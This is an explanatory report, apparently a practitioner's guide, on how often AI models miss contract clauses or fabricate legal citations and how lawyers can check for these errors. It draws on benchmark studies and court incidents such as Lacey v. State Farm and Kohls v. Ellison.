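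A model that nearly always returns something will rarely miss a clause outright, so Gemma's zero may be less impressive than Liu and colleagues say. The same trade-off appeared when Tekin (2026), in *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD*, tuned an older model to find as many clauses as possible. The model found 82.2% of the marked passages, but also returned text for 45.4% of the questions that had no clause. This is often a good trade for a reviewer, because a false clause comes with a quotation that the lawyer can read and reject, while a false "none" comes with no text to check.

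The miss rate also leaves out incomplete answers. GPT-4.1's scores imply that it returned the full marked text for only about 69% of the clauses that existed. It wrongly classified another 7% as absent, so for the remaining 24% or so it returned something incomplete or wrong.

Scores differ between clause types in ways an average doesn't show. GPT-4.1 mini scored around 0.9 out of 1 for governing law but close to zero for uncapped liability, joint ownership of intellectual property and the notice needed to stop a renewal. These scores are rough because some clause types are rare. Tekin found that only nine of the 41 types had at least 30 contracts with the clause and 30 without it.

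### How well models notice terms that someone removed or altered

ContractEval tests whether a model finds a clause that is in the contract, while Roy Choudhury and colleagues built the CLAUSE benchmark to test whether a model notices errors or omissions in the contract itself. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to introduce flaws into real contracts, producing more than 7,500 altered versions. The flaws were missing necessary terms, vague wording, contradictions, inconsistent terminology and misplaced clauses.

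The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. A model received credit for locating a flaw if it quoted at least one sentence of the altered passage. The models missed 52% to 91% of the omissions, depending on the model, contracts and prompt. The paper's text and table labels disagree about which of two columns is the miss rate, so this range covers both. On the CUAD contracts, when the prompt included no example, the models missed omissions 4 to 13 percentage points more often than other flaws.

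Asking a yes-or-no question worked no better. When the researchers asked whether a contract contained any discrepancy, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged more than 90% of the altered CUAD contracts, but about half of its warnings were false.

These miss rates may overstate the danger. An AI system wrote the flaws, and the three people who checked a quarter of them were language-technology researchers, so a practising lawyer might consider some of the omissions harmless. The task was also harder than a normal contract review because the models had no list of clauses to look for.

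Both benchmarks used models from 2025 or earlier, and there is little evidence on newer ones. Hübers and colleagues had an expert check 41 answers from GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, and all 41 were right. But a system with a 7% error rate, about GPT-4.1's miss rate, would get 41 in a row right about one time in twenty. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026), a study of a small model for Japanese law, reports that the model identified 24% of the points that a lawyer-supervised committee had written about individual clauses, about half as many as Claude Opus. That test measures legal judgment about a clause the model has already been given, so it doesn't show how often models miss clauses. Current models probably overlook fewer clauses than GPT-4.1 did, but a firm that needs a figure for its own contracts will have to measure it.

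### How much human reviewers miss

*Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers* (Martin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest human baseline. The researchers, who work for the legal software company Onit, gave ten procurement contracts and a checklist of required standards to junior lawyers and outsourced reviewers, then compared their answers with the majority view of senior lawyers.

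| Reviewer | Issues missed | Relevant passages missed |
|---|---|---|
| Junior lawyers | 15.5% | 45.8% |
| Outsourced reviewers | 17.7% | 33.4% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 9.0% | 42.5% |

Both people and models often found no issue where one existed. The senior lawyers disagreed with each other more than members of either other group did, so some of these misses may be differences of opinion.

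In a Vals AI study, lawyers who didn't know they were being studied scored 71.1% on extracting information from documents, and four AI products scored between 64.0% and 75.1%.

Neither study counted overlooked clauses the way ContractEval did, so the human rate of 15% to 18% isn't directly comparable to the model rate of 7%. But the studies do undermine the assumption that a lawyer's unaided reading is a reliable standard. A human check is still valuable because a person searching separately may find a clause the model overlooked, even if they miss others.

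### A procedure for contracts

1. **Confirm that the document set is complete.** List every schedule, exhibit, amendment and side letter that the contract mentions, and compare the list with the files the system received. Ask for anything missing. Until it arrives, mark the answers that could depend on it as unverified.
2. **Fix the list of clause types before opening the analysis.** Write down what counts as each type. CUAD's question about change of control, for example, covers a right to terminate as well as a requirement for consent or notice, and it includes mergers and sales of shares.
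3. **Check positive findings against the quoted text.** Read the whole clause in the contract, look up its defined terms, and see whether an exception or amendment changes it. Then look for further clauses on the same subject.
4. **Search again for each clause reported missing.** Try different words, since a change-of-control clause may refer only to "merger" or "beneficial ownership". Go through the headings, the definitions and the titles of the schedules. Asking the same model again is a weaker check, because it may overlook the clause for the same reason.
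5. **Read a random sample of the negative findings in full.** For each one, read the entire contract and its attachments for that clause type. This can reveal clauses that neither the system nor the second search found.

### A worked sample of 40 contracts

Suppose an AI system checks 40 contracts for 12 types of clause and gives a lawyer 480 answers. The clause is present in 180 cases and absent in 300. Suppose also that the system misses 7% of the clauses that are present and, to keep the example simple, that it never reports one that is absent.

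- clauses wrongly reported missing: 180 × 0.07 = 12.6
- all negative answers: 300 + 12.6 = 312.6
- share of negative answers that are wrong: 12.6 / 312.6 ≈ 4%

The share is lower than the miss rate because most of the negative answers concern clauses that really are absent.

To find out how many negative answers to read, start with the chance that any one of them is correct, about 0.96. The chance that *n* randomly chosen answers are all correct is about 0.96 multiplied by itself *n* times. For a 95% chance of meeting at least one error, that must fall to 5% or less:

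*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0403) ≈ 73

(This formula assumes a very large pool. With only 313 negative answers and no repeats, 64 would be enough.)

The calculation also assumes that the reader recognizes every clause the analysis missed. If the reader recognizes only 85% of them, about the rate at which Martin's junior lawyers caught issues, the number rises from 73 to 86.

On average, a sample of 73 would contain about three of the roughly 13 errors. If the lawyer finds one, about ten more are probably still in the unread answers. The next step is to work out why the system missed the clause and search all 40 contracts for others like it. If the clause was in an amendment, for instance, every contract with an amendment needs another look.

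If the lawyer finds no errors in the sample, close to 4% of the answers could still be wrong, which would mean a dozen overlooked clauses. A more accurate system also takes more reading to test. At Claude Sonnet 4's miss rate of 2.5%, only four or five negative answers would be wrong, and the lawyer would have to read roughly half of the pool to have the same chance of finding one.

Sampling therefore helps a lawyer decide how far to trust a batch of answers, but it is unreliable for finding one particular clause. If a single overlooked change-of-control clause could ruin the deal, the lawyer should read every contract for which the system reported none, and sample only for the other clause types.

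## Checking citations and quotations in a legal draft

Unlike a contract, a decision cited in a court filing has to be found before anyone can check the draft against it. The citation shows where to find it, but a language model can easily imitate a citation because they all follow the same rigid format.

### How a case citation is built

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, a Princeton study of false citations in US courts, use this example:

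> *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993)

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *Aves v. Shah* | The parties |
| 997 | The volume |
| F.2d | The reporter, meaning the series of books that prints the decisions (here the *Federal Reporter*, second series) |
| 762 | The page where the decision begins |
| 767 | The pincite, the exact page that supports the point |
| 10th Cir. | The court, here the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit |
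| 1993 | The year of the decision |

Many decisions never appear in a printed volume and have a database number instead, such as "2019 WL 1396975", where WL stands for the commercial database Westlaw.

Almost any volume and page number looks valid in a citation, because citations have no built-in check for errors. A bank card number does, since its last digit is calculated from the others, and a mistyped number usually fails at once. Some combinations of volume and year are impossible, since volume numbers rise over time and volume 997 can't date from 1960. But a model trained on many real citations will usually avoid that mistake.

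### Five types of error

Liu and colleagues sort the false citations in real filings into five types. The first is a *non-existent citation*. In a 2025 Nevada case, a plaintiff without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which matches no real case. A checker needs only a database's index of cases to find this error.

Looking up a false citation can still bring up a real decision. In *Bevins v. Colgate-Palmolive*, a lawyer cited a Pennsylvania decision, *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services*, as 2019 WL 1396975. That number belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*, a federal case from New York. Anyone who entered the number and saw a decision appear might have marked the citation as verified. To catch the mismatch, the checker has to compare the case name in the database with the one in the draft.

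With a *wrong pincite*, the number and names are correct but the cited page doesn't support the point. People make this mistake too. A brief in *Gametek v. Zynga*, written before AI drafting was common, cited page 67 of a Supreme Court decision for something on page 68. A reader would soon find the right page there, but a pincite that is far off may mean that the point isn't in the decision at all. The checker has to open the cited page in a copy with the official page numbers, which free databases often lack.

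A draft can also cite the right page but misquote it. In *Harris v. Take-Two Interactive*, the plaintiff quoted the Supreme Court's decision in *Chambers v. NASCO* as recognizing "the inherent power to police themselves and to sanction bad-faith litigation conduct". Those words aren't in the decision. *Chambers* does concern courts' inherent power to punish bad faith, so someone who opened it only to confirm the subject would have missed the error. A checker can catch a misquotation by searching the full text for the exact words.

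The last type is a *misstated holding*, an error about the legal rule on which a court decided the case. In *Jakes v. Youngblood*, a lawyer cited a real Pennsylvania decision, *Blackwell v. Eskin*, for the rule that a plaintiff must identify the exact defamatory words and their origin, but the decision contains no such rule. The checker has to read the opinion, because a quotation search can't reveal this error if the draft paraphrases, and it can also pass a genuine quotation from a dissent.

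Liu, Stammbach and Henderson point out in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that a database lookup therefore exposes only the first two types. Checking for the other three requires the text of the decision.

Misstated holdings are common. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI errors, 1,264 of them from 2026. In 933 matters (42%), someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it doesn't support. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a more extreme ratio when 15 models answered questions about Colombian law. Of 5,140 citations, 45.2% pointed to a real provision that didn't support the claim and only 1.6% to one that didn't exist. Checking whether each provision existed would have caught about one bad citation in 29. (Another AI model did the sorting, but a legal team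 that checked a subset of the answers agreed with its warnings 91% of the time.)

One reason may be that models choose the closest authority when the right one isn't available. Demir gave six language models passages from US court opinions, with the holding of a cited case blanked out, and asked them to pick the missing holding from a list. In 1,670 items, he replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so the right answer was "none of these". Each model still picked a holding in between 38% and 86% of those items. He used fairly cheap models on low reasoning settings, so stronger models may do better.

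### Fabrication rates across ChatGPT models

Liu and colleagues also tested whether newer models invent fewer cases. They took filings that contained AI fabrications, worked out what prompts might have produced them, and gave 92 such prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models. Each had been the default for free users at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. They then checked more than 8,000 citations against Westlaw and CourtListener, a free database run by a non-profit.

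| Model | False citations |
|---|---|
| Early GPT-3.5 models | about 25% |
| Best GPT-4o release, mid-2024 | 1.23% |
| GPT-5.1, late 2025 | 6.57% |

These rates cover only non-existent citations and mismatched names. The researchers didn't count wrong pincites, misquotations or misstated holdings, so the share of citations with some error must be higher.

The newer models also cited more cases per document. Across all eight models the average was about 11 citations (8,000 divided by 736 documents). If each citation is false independently of the others, the chance that a document with 11 citations contains at least one false one is:

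- at 1.23%: 1 − 0.9877¹¹ ≈ 13%
- at 6.57%: 1 − 0.9343¹¹ ≈ 53%

False citations probably cluster in some documents, which would lower both figures. Even so, an error rate that sounds tolerable for one citation gives a whole brief too high a chance of containing a false one.

The cited cases also became more obscure. Other decisions had cited the typical case in a GPT-3.5 draft more than 500 times, but the median for one GPT-4o model was 105 citations. A lawyer may recognize a landmark case and know roughly what it decided, but has to look up an obscure one.

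*NitiBench+* (2026) tested 33 models on Thai legislation and found that the best almost never invented a provision, even from memory. With a search tool, all 13 proprietary models invented none or almost none. Liu and colleagues' conclusion that the problem won't correct itself as models improve is therefore too pessimistic about invented authorities, at least for the best current models. However, a country's legislation is a much smaller body of text than American case law, and some weaker models did badly. GLM 5.3 Flash invented 14.9% of its citations when working from memory.

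Web search helps models less with reporting what a source says than with citing one that exists. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models on deliberately difficult questions about law, medicine, research and coding, and counted a claim as false if its source didn't exist or didn't support it. Claude Opus 4.5's average rate of false claims was about 60% without web search and 30% with it. Models often cited a suitable source for details it didn't contain. As drafting tools search more, database lookups will probably catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

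### The manual check

1. List every authority in the draft, including statutes, footnotes and short forms such as "*Benson*, 409 U.S. at 67". Next to each, copy the sentence it supports, any quotation and the pincite.
2. Retrieve each authority from a legal database, not from the tool that wrote the draft.
3. Match the names, court and year with the database record.
4. Search the opinion for each quotation word for word. Confirm that it is on the cited page and that the court is giving its own view, not describing a party's argument.
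5. Read the cited passage and enough around it to know the facts, the question before the court and the outcome. Write down in one sentence what the court decided, then compare that with the draft.
6. Check the later history in a citator, a service that lists later decisions reversing, overruling or criticizing a case.
7. Search independently for controlling authority that the draft left out, meaning law that the court has to follow.

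The first six steps are a support check, and the seventh is a coverage check.

The drafting tool is a poor substitute for the database in step 2. In *LegalCiteBench*, Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) gave 21 models descriptions of legal problems from real US opinions and asked for the authorities the court had cited. The models had no access to search, and none scored above 7 out of 100. A different but valid case earned no credit, but failed answers nearly always named a specific authority instead of expressing uncertainty. Instructing the models to express uncertainty reduced these confident answers but didn't make the citations more accurate.

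Even an AI research assistant inside a legal database isn't a substitute for reading the court's opinion. Demir cites an evaluation in which commercial assistants gave false or unsupported answers to 17% to 33% of queries. He also mentions a federal case from October 2026 in which someone admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

A failed lookup doesn't prove that a case is fake. When Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 citations from appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, about 10% were missing from CourtListener. Most of those were Westlaw or Lexis numbers. The checker should try a second database, but not everyone has access to one. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a lawyer who took on public defence cases reported relying on a free service from the state bar because they couldn't afford Westlaw.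 A lawyer who can't open a decision anywhere shouldn't cite it.

Matching the court in step 3 can also reveal that a real decision comes from a court whose rulings don't apply. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania identified eight instances in a single motion where a cited authority came from the wrong jurisdiction, didn't support the point or was quoted inaccurately.

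For step 4, searching for four or five distinctive words works better than searching for the whole sentence, because a bracket or an ellipsis can make the longer search fail. If the words aren't in the cited case, the next search should cover the entire database, since the quotation may be real but attributed to the wrong case. Skadden's *Robo-Counsel* (2025) describes a Delaware judge who ran this wider search on Westlaw in *An v. Archblock* and didn't find the quotations in any state or federal case.

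Step 6 catches decisions that pass every earlier check but are no longer good law. *Fletcher v. District of Columbia*, 370 F.3d 1223, is a real appeals court decision from 2004, but the court vacated its judgment after a rehearing. A brief that cited only the first decision could quote it accurately and still be wrong about the law. CourtListener doesn't show whether a decision is still good law, so this step needs another service.

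The last step should start from the legal question, because searching from the draft's citations tends to lead back to the same cases. Good starting points are the governing statute, recent decisions of the court that will hear the case, and the other side's brief. Asking a model what is missing is unreliable. When Chen and colleagues gave models some of a court's authorities and asked for the rest, the best score was again below 7 out of 100. A lawyer can reasonably stop when new searches keep returning the same decisions.

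### A worked paragraph

This paragraph is invented, and so are its cases and the state of Westmark, whose reports it cites. It comes from a brief for a tenant whose landlord wants to evict him for paying late:

> A landlord who regularly accepts late rent cannot evict the tenant for paying late again. *Hollis v. Crane*, 212 Westm. 340, 346 (2009). Accepting late rent "waives the right to strict performance." *Ortega v. Bright Homes*, 231 Westm. 88, 93 (2014). This is true even if the lease says otherwise. *Dunmore v. Pike*, 240 Westm. 15, 21 (2017).

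| Check | *Hollis* | *Ortega* | *Dunmore* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the number lead to a decision? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Do the names match? | No, the decision is *Baker v. Town of Ellery* | Yes | Yes |
| Is the cited page about this point? | No, *Baker* is about zoning | Yes | Yes |
| Is the quotation exact? | No quotation | No, the court wrote "may waive the right to strict performance if the tenant relied on it" | No quotation |
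| Does the decision support the sentence? | No | Only if the tenant relied on it | No, page 21 describes the tenant's argument, and the court rejects it on page 23 |

A search by party name finds no *Hollis v. Crane* anywhere. The citator shows that *Ortega* and *Dunmore* are still good law. An independent search finds that the draft omitted a 2021 statute requiring landlords to give ten days' written notice before evicting anyone for late rent.

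A hurried lawyer might delete the *Hollis* citation, take the quotation marks off the *Ortega* sentence and leave *Dunmore* alone. Every remaining citation would then lead to a real case with the right name, but all three sentences would still misstate the law. A proper correction changes the argument:

> A landlord who accepts late rent may waive strict performance if the tenant relied on that acceptance (*Ortega*, at 93), but a clause in the lease can prevent the waiver (*Dunmore*, at 23). In either case, the 2021 statute requires the landlord to give ten days' written notice first.

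The lawyer now has to find out whether the lease has such a clause, whether the tenant relied on the landlord's conduct, and whether the landlord gave notice.

### Leiske v. Kidd

Vice Chancellor Lori Will's letter opinion (2026) in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.* describes a lawyer making much the same hurried repair in a Delaware Court of Chancery dispute over the advance payment of legal fees. The plaintiffs filed a brief on January 22, 2026. Five days later, the defendants pointed out that it contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions.

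The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer acknowledged that he had used an AI tool to revise the brief and had not verified the citations, and he blamed an oversight in a paralegal's review. He also filed a corrected brief, which removed the quotation marks from the false statements of law but kept the statements. For example, it still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the idea that fiduciaries' financial interests nearly always align with those of the organizations they serve. That idea does not appear in *Perconti*, which is about someone using company funds for personal benefit.

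Removing the quotation marks turned misquotations into misstated holdings, which are harder to find because a judge can search for a quotation but has to read the decision to check a paraphrase. When the defendants objected, the lawyer replied that the authorities "are real" and "support the arguments advanced". Looking up the authorities could show whether they were real, but not whether they supported the arguments.

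On July 1, Will ordered the lawyer and his firm to show why she shouldn't sanction them. She asked him to explain why he had kept the flawed propositions and whether he had personally read the opinions before filing the correction. She wrote that a lawyer can't hand the duty to verify to a paralegal, "much less" to an AI program.

*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the lawyer left the citation check to a junior attorney and a paralegal, then filed the brief without rechecking the citations. The plaintiffs won the fee dispute in February, and in November the court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500. It did not penalize the firm, which had a written policy on reviewing AI output and had trained its staff.

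Courts in other cases have also considered how well lawyers corrected their errors. Barago (2026), in *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street*, describes a court that sanctioned lawyers who had failed to correct all the errors their opponent identified and had blamed a law clerk. By contrast, the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware declined to sanction a lawyer who quickly disclosed his AI errors and took full responsibility.

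A lawyer correcting a false citation should start with the sentence it was meant to support. If no authority supports that sentence, the lawyer has to delete it, along with any argument that depends on it. The lawyer should also check earlier filings in the same case. In *Leiske*, the defendants found similar citation problems in the plaintiffs' summary judgment briefs.

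## How fabricated citations passed review at large firms and in expert testimony

In *Leiske*, one lawyer relied on two colleagues to check his citations. At a large firm, many more people may handle a filing, and they have missed fabricated citations too. An expert on misinformation also missed some in his own evidence, as did the government lawyers who filed it. In four such incidents, court papers show at least part of how the citations got from an AI tool into the filing. Most of the detail comes from the people who made the mistakes, so it matters which of their statements a court later accepted.

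### Lacey v. State Farm: an outline passed between two firms

This is the best documented incident, because three of the lawyers described under oath what they had done. Their client, Jacquelyn Lacey, was suing her insurer, which refused to hand over parts of its claims file on the ground that they were privileged. Two firms represented her, Ellis George and K&L Gates. Michael Wilner, a retired judge whom the court had appointed to handle the dispute, asked both sides for a short extra brief. His sanctions order in the records of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025), with the lawyers' declarations attached, gives this sequence:

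| April 2025 | Who | What they did | What they assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Trent Copeland, partner at Ellis George | Emailed an outline with citations from three AI tools, without mentioning AI | Whoever drafted the brief would check the cases |
| 9–11 | Keian Vahedy, associate at K&L Gates | Drafted the brief and verified on Westlaw the cases he had found himself | Copeland's cases had already been through a check |
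| 12–13 | Ryan Keech, partner at K&L Gates | Commented on the argument and the choice of facts | The final stage would include a citation check |
| 13–14 | Copeland's firm | Approved, finalized and filed the brief | Someone had completed the citation check |

Copeland used CoCounsel and Westlaw's AI, which are products for lawyers, and Google's Gemini. He couldn't say which of them had produced the errors, or whether he had copied something incorrectly.

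About nine of the 27 legal citations in the ten-page brief were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases didn't exist. Vahedy had a legal database open while drafting and used it properly on his own cases. He didn't use it on Copeland's because he had once worked at Ellis George and trusted its standards. Once both sets were in the same brief, a reader couldn't tell which cases anyone had looked up.

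K&L Gates does not let its lawyers use an AI tool until they have been trained in it. That policy kept AI out of the firm's own drafting, but another firm emailed it material that contained the errors.

Wilner found the first errors himself. The brief's quotation from *National Steel Products* strongly favoured Lacey, so he opened the decision on Westlaw to read more, and the quoted words weren't there. He then searched for *Booth v. Allstate*, first by citation and then by name, and found nothing. He later wrote that the false material had almost ended up in a judicial order.

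He emailed the lawyers about those two citations just after 4 pm on the day of filing. Around two hours later they filed a new version with both replaced, and Vahedy wrote that the originals had been "inadvertently included". He had checked the replacement text, but nobody had checked the rest of the brief, which still contained about half a dozen AI errors. Keech said under oath that he had expected the problem to be limited to the two citations and had blamed it on the formatting trouble the team had been having that day.

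The replacements also contained errors. The new quotation from *National Steel Products* was genuine, but the brief still gave the old page number. The brief also replaced *Booth* with an Arizona Supreme Court decision, which it cited to support a sentence about how California courts view the issue.

Copeland, Keech and Vahedy went through every citation only after Wilner had ordered a sworn explanation. Each listed the same ten problems, including a second invented case, *Davis v. City of Santa Ana*, that Wilner had not asked about. The lists aren't independent, since Copeland had compared his findings with his colleagues'. All three placed the *National Steel Products* passage on page 477, but Wilner had found it on page 483.

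### Concord v. Anthropic: checkers who opened the article

Nobody in *Lacey* opened the sources that mattered, but an error still got through in a lawsuit by music publishers against the AI company Anthropic, where the checkers had opened the source.

In a sworn declaration about sampling, Ms. Chen, a witness for Anthropic, proposed a 25% margin of error for very rare events. A footnote cited an article in *The American Statistician*. Ivana Dukanovic, one of Anthropic's lawyers at Latham & Watkins, later explained how the error in the footnote occurred (*Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365*, 2025).

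1. A colleague found the article with a Google search.
2. Dukanovic gave the link to Claude, Anthropic's own chatbot, and asked for a properly formatted legal citation.
3. Claude returned the right journal, year and link, with the wrong title and the wrong authors.
4. The team clicked on the link, confirmed that the article supported Chen's statement, and corrected the volume and page numbers. They didn't notice the title or the authors.

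The correct title and authors were on the article the team was reading, but the team was checking whether the article supported the testimony, and it did well enough for their purposes. Nobody compared the footnote with the article item by item. The team also missed two smaller changes that Claude had made, one of which turned the title "Computing Necessary Sample Size" into "Sample Size Estimation". A reader who knows roughly what a source is about will accept either title, much as people accept Moses in a question about Noah.

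The publishers' lawyer, Matthew Oppenheim, raised the footnote at a hearing on May 13, 2025. Latham's lawyers seemed surprised, according to Law360's *Did AI Co. Anthropic's Expert Cite AI-Hallucinated Study?*. They had probably checked the footnote by following its link, which leads to a real article, while the publishers' side had probably searched for the stated title and authors and found that no such article exists.

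The two sides then disagreed about what kind of error it was. Dukanovic called it "an honest citation mistake and not a fabrication of authority". In Concord Music Group's *Publishers’ Response to Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* (2025), the publishers' lawyers answered that Claude had made up an article. They also disputed that the real article helped Chen, because it suggests margins anywhere from 10% to 50%, while Anthropic had told the court that 25% was "widely accepted". The publishers seem right on the second point, since a range that wide includes 25% but doesn't single it out as a standard.

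Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen had already said at the hearing that a missed citation and an AI hallucination are very different. After reading both explanations, she treated the issue as serious and struck part of the declaration, according to Libertarian Guide's *Judge Strikes Part of Anthropic (Claude.AI) Expert’s Declaration*, which reprints her words.

### Kohls v. Ellison: the placeholder that disappeared

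Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies misinformation, wrote an expert declaration in 2024 to help Minnesota defend its law banning election deepfakes. He asked GPT-4o to draft short paragraphs from his bullet points. According to Dechert (2024), a law firm that summarized the court papers, he had typed "[cite]" in the bullet points as a reminder to add a reference later. The model replaced the reminders with references to articles that don't exist.

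Hancock's notes contained reminders to add citations, which GPT-4o replaced with false references. He pasted the resulting paragraphs into his declaration and edited them at length. Techdirt's *Professor Apologizes For Using Fake AI-Generated Citations* quotes his explanation that he overlooked the false references because the reminders were gone. The reminders had the same purpose as the marks in the dictation study by Zhou and colleagues, where transcriptionists marked the words they couldn't make out so the doctor could see the gaps.

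Two later checks could have caught the error. Hancock normally validates his references with citation software when he writes for academic journals, but he skipped that step for the court. The Minnesota Attorney General's office, which filed the declaration, said it had relied on him to identify the literature.

Lawyers for the other side discovered that two of the cited articles didn't exist. A third was real but had the wrong authors. In Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Plaintiffs’ Response Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Keith Ellison’s Motion* (2024), they argued that a careful review would have alerted Hancock to articles in his own field that he had never heard of. The criticism is fair, although experts tend to read past a plausible title on a familiar subject. The lawyers also pointed out that Eugene Volokh, a law professor with no part in the case, had confirmed the error eight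 days before the Attorney General's office told the court.

Hancock offered an amended declaration with real references. In it, he cited his own editorial to support the claim that people believe deepfake videos more readily than false text. His opponents objected that the editorial reports roughly equal success at detecting deception in text, audio and video, and only speculates that deepfakes could do more harm. If they are right, he replaced a nonexistent source with a real one that doesn't support the claim.

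Judge Laura Provinzino of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota excluded the whole declaration in January 2025 without having to decide that. She believed that Hancock had made an innocent mistake, but wrote in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs’ Motion to Exclude* that the false citations shattered his credibility with the court. She added that lawyers may now need to ask their witnesses whether they used AI and what they did to verify its output.

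### In re Prince Global Holdings: a firm with training and a citation review

Sullivan & Cromwell, a large New York firm, had more safeguards than anyone else in these incidents. On April 9, 2026, it filed an emergency motion in a US bankruptcy court for the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings. Nine days later, partner Andrew Dietderich wrote to the judge that the motion contained AI hallucinations.

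Sullivan & Cromwell's letter, *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited* (2026), describes the firm's precautions. Lawyers must complete two training modules before they can use generative AI, and the firm tracks who has done so. The training tells them to "trust nothing and verify everything", and the office manual requires them to check every answer and citation an AI program gives them. The firm also has a separate review process for legal citations in general. Dietderich wrote that the firm's lawyers had not followed the AI policy, and that the citation review had then missed both the AI errors and others that seemed at least partly manual.

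Boies Schiller Flexner, an opposing firm, found the errors. Dietderich heard about them on a Thursday evening, called Boies Schiller on Friday to thank them and apologize, and sent the letter on Saturday.

Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations’ Letter* counts roughly 40 corrections. The schedule attached to the letter has 42 entries, and half of them concern the motion. The rest correct the petition, two routine motions and two witness declarations. Many entries only change a page number, but some go further:

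- The motion cited *In re Soundview Elite* as a 2014 decision in volume 503 of the bankruptcy reports. The right decision is from 2016 and is in volume 543. The motion had also put a sentence about irreparable harm in quotation marks, which the firm replaced with a paraphrase.
- The motion quoted *In re Team Systems* as saying that the defendants had "obscured the disposition of estate assets". The corrected version quotes different words.
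- The motion described one decision as granting discovery. The correction says that it upheld the service of a subpoena.

Dietderich said that the firm did not believe AI had caused the errors outside the motion, but one entry makes that a little hard to accept. A witness declaration had cited two reports on scam compounds in Southeast Asia, one from the United Nations human rights office and one from Amnesty International. Each citation gave the right main title but a wrong subtitle that suited the subject. A person working from memory could make that mistake, but it looks more like what Claude did to the footnote in *Concord* than like a typing error.

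The letter leaves out who used AI, who reviewed the citations, and whether that reviewer opened any of the decisions. A word search of each cited decision would have exposed the false quotations, so the reviewer probably didn't run one on those passages and may have checked only that the citations were in the right form. The bankruptcy court does not appear to have ruled on the errors.

Earlier in 2026, in a case against Amazon, a lawyer at another firm put AI-generated material into a joint filing with Boies Schiller, which failed to catch it, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026). Boies Schiller later found AI errors in an opponent's filing. Lawyers look for weaknesses in the authorities an opponent cites, a motive they lack when reviewing a trusted colleague's work.

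### Crown prosecutors and a last-minute brief in Delaware

Fabricated cases have come from public prosecutors as well. In July 2026 it emerged that the Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes criminal cases in England and Wales, had cited two invented cases in written submissions to the High Court in an extradition appeal. LawFuel's *Prosecution Lawyers to Apologise for Robot-Written Legal Submissions* (2026) doesn't identify who wrote the submissions or who discovered the problem. It quotes the judgment of Mr Justice Sweeting, who gave the operative cause as "human error in the failure to verify the authorities" and recorded that the false cases had made no difference to the outcome. The prosecutors described the episode as isolated, but they could know that only if someone had checked their other submissions.

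A federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules over a brief with AI-generated authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them, as Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports. The third was the local counsel, a lawyer admitted in the state who works alongside colleagues from elsewhere. He said he had received the brief at the last minute, but he took responsibility for its errors. The late handover seems to have helped him avoid that penalty, though it didn't excuse him from the duty to check the brief.

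### Who had the source open

| Incident | Who had the source open before filing | What got through | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lacey* | Vahedy, for his own cases only | Two invented cases, false quotations, wrong pages | Wilner, then the lawyers on his orders |
| *Concord* | The legal team and, according to Dukanovic, the witness | A real article with an invented title and authors | Opposing lawyers |
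| *Kohls* | Nobody, for the two invented articles | Two invented articles, and a real one with the wrong authors | Opposing lawyers |
| *Prince Global* | The firm hasn't disclosed this | False quotations, and real cases with wrong details | Opposing lawyers |
| Crown Prosecution Service | Unknown | Two invented cases | Unknown |

*Booth*, *Davis* and both of Hancock's articles were invented, so anyone who had tried to look them up would have found nothing. These errors show that nobody tried. The errors in *Concord* are weaker evidence of neglect, because the checkers did the harder part of the job. They read the source and judged whether it supported the statement, but missed an error that they could have caught by comparing the citation with the source line by line. Most of Sullivan & Cromwell's errors were also in citations to real decisions, where the volume, page or quotation was wrong.

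In every incident where the finder is known, the first person to notice the error was outside the team that wrote the document. But when a colleague finds a false citation before filing, there is no court record of it, so these incidents are not evidence that colleagues are bad at finding such errors.

### How each reviewer came to rely on another

Keech wrote that he "presumed, but did not specifically confirm" that a citation check would take place. The three lawyers in *Lacey* made similar assumptions. The partner who had used AI expected the drafters to check the citations, the drafter thought the partner already had, and the second partner expected a check at the end. Similar handovers occurred in the other incidents. Minnesota's lawyers relied on their expert for the literature, and Boies Schiller had a co-counsel in the Amazon case.

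Suppose three lawyers review a document. If each opens every source and catches 70% of the bad citations, and they miss different ones at random, about 3% of the bad citations survive (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If each skips the sources because they assume the other two will check them, all of the bad citations survive. People at the firm would describe both documents as reviewed by three lawyers.

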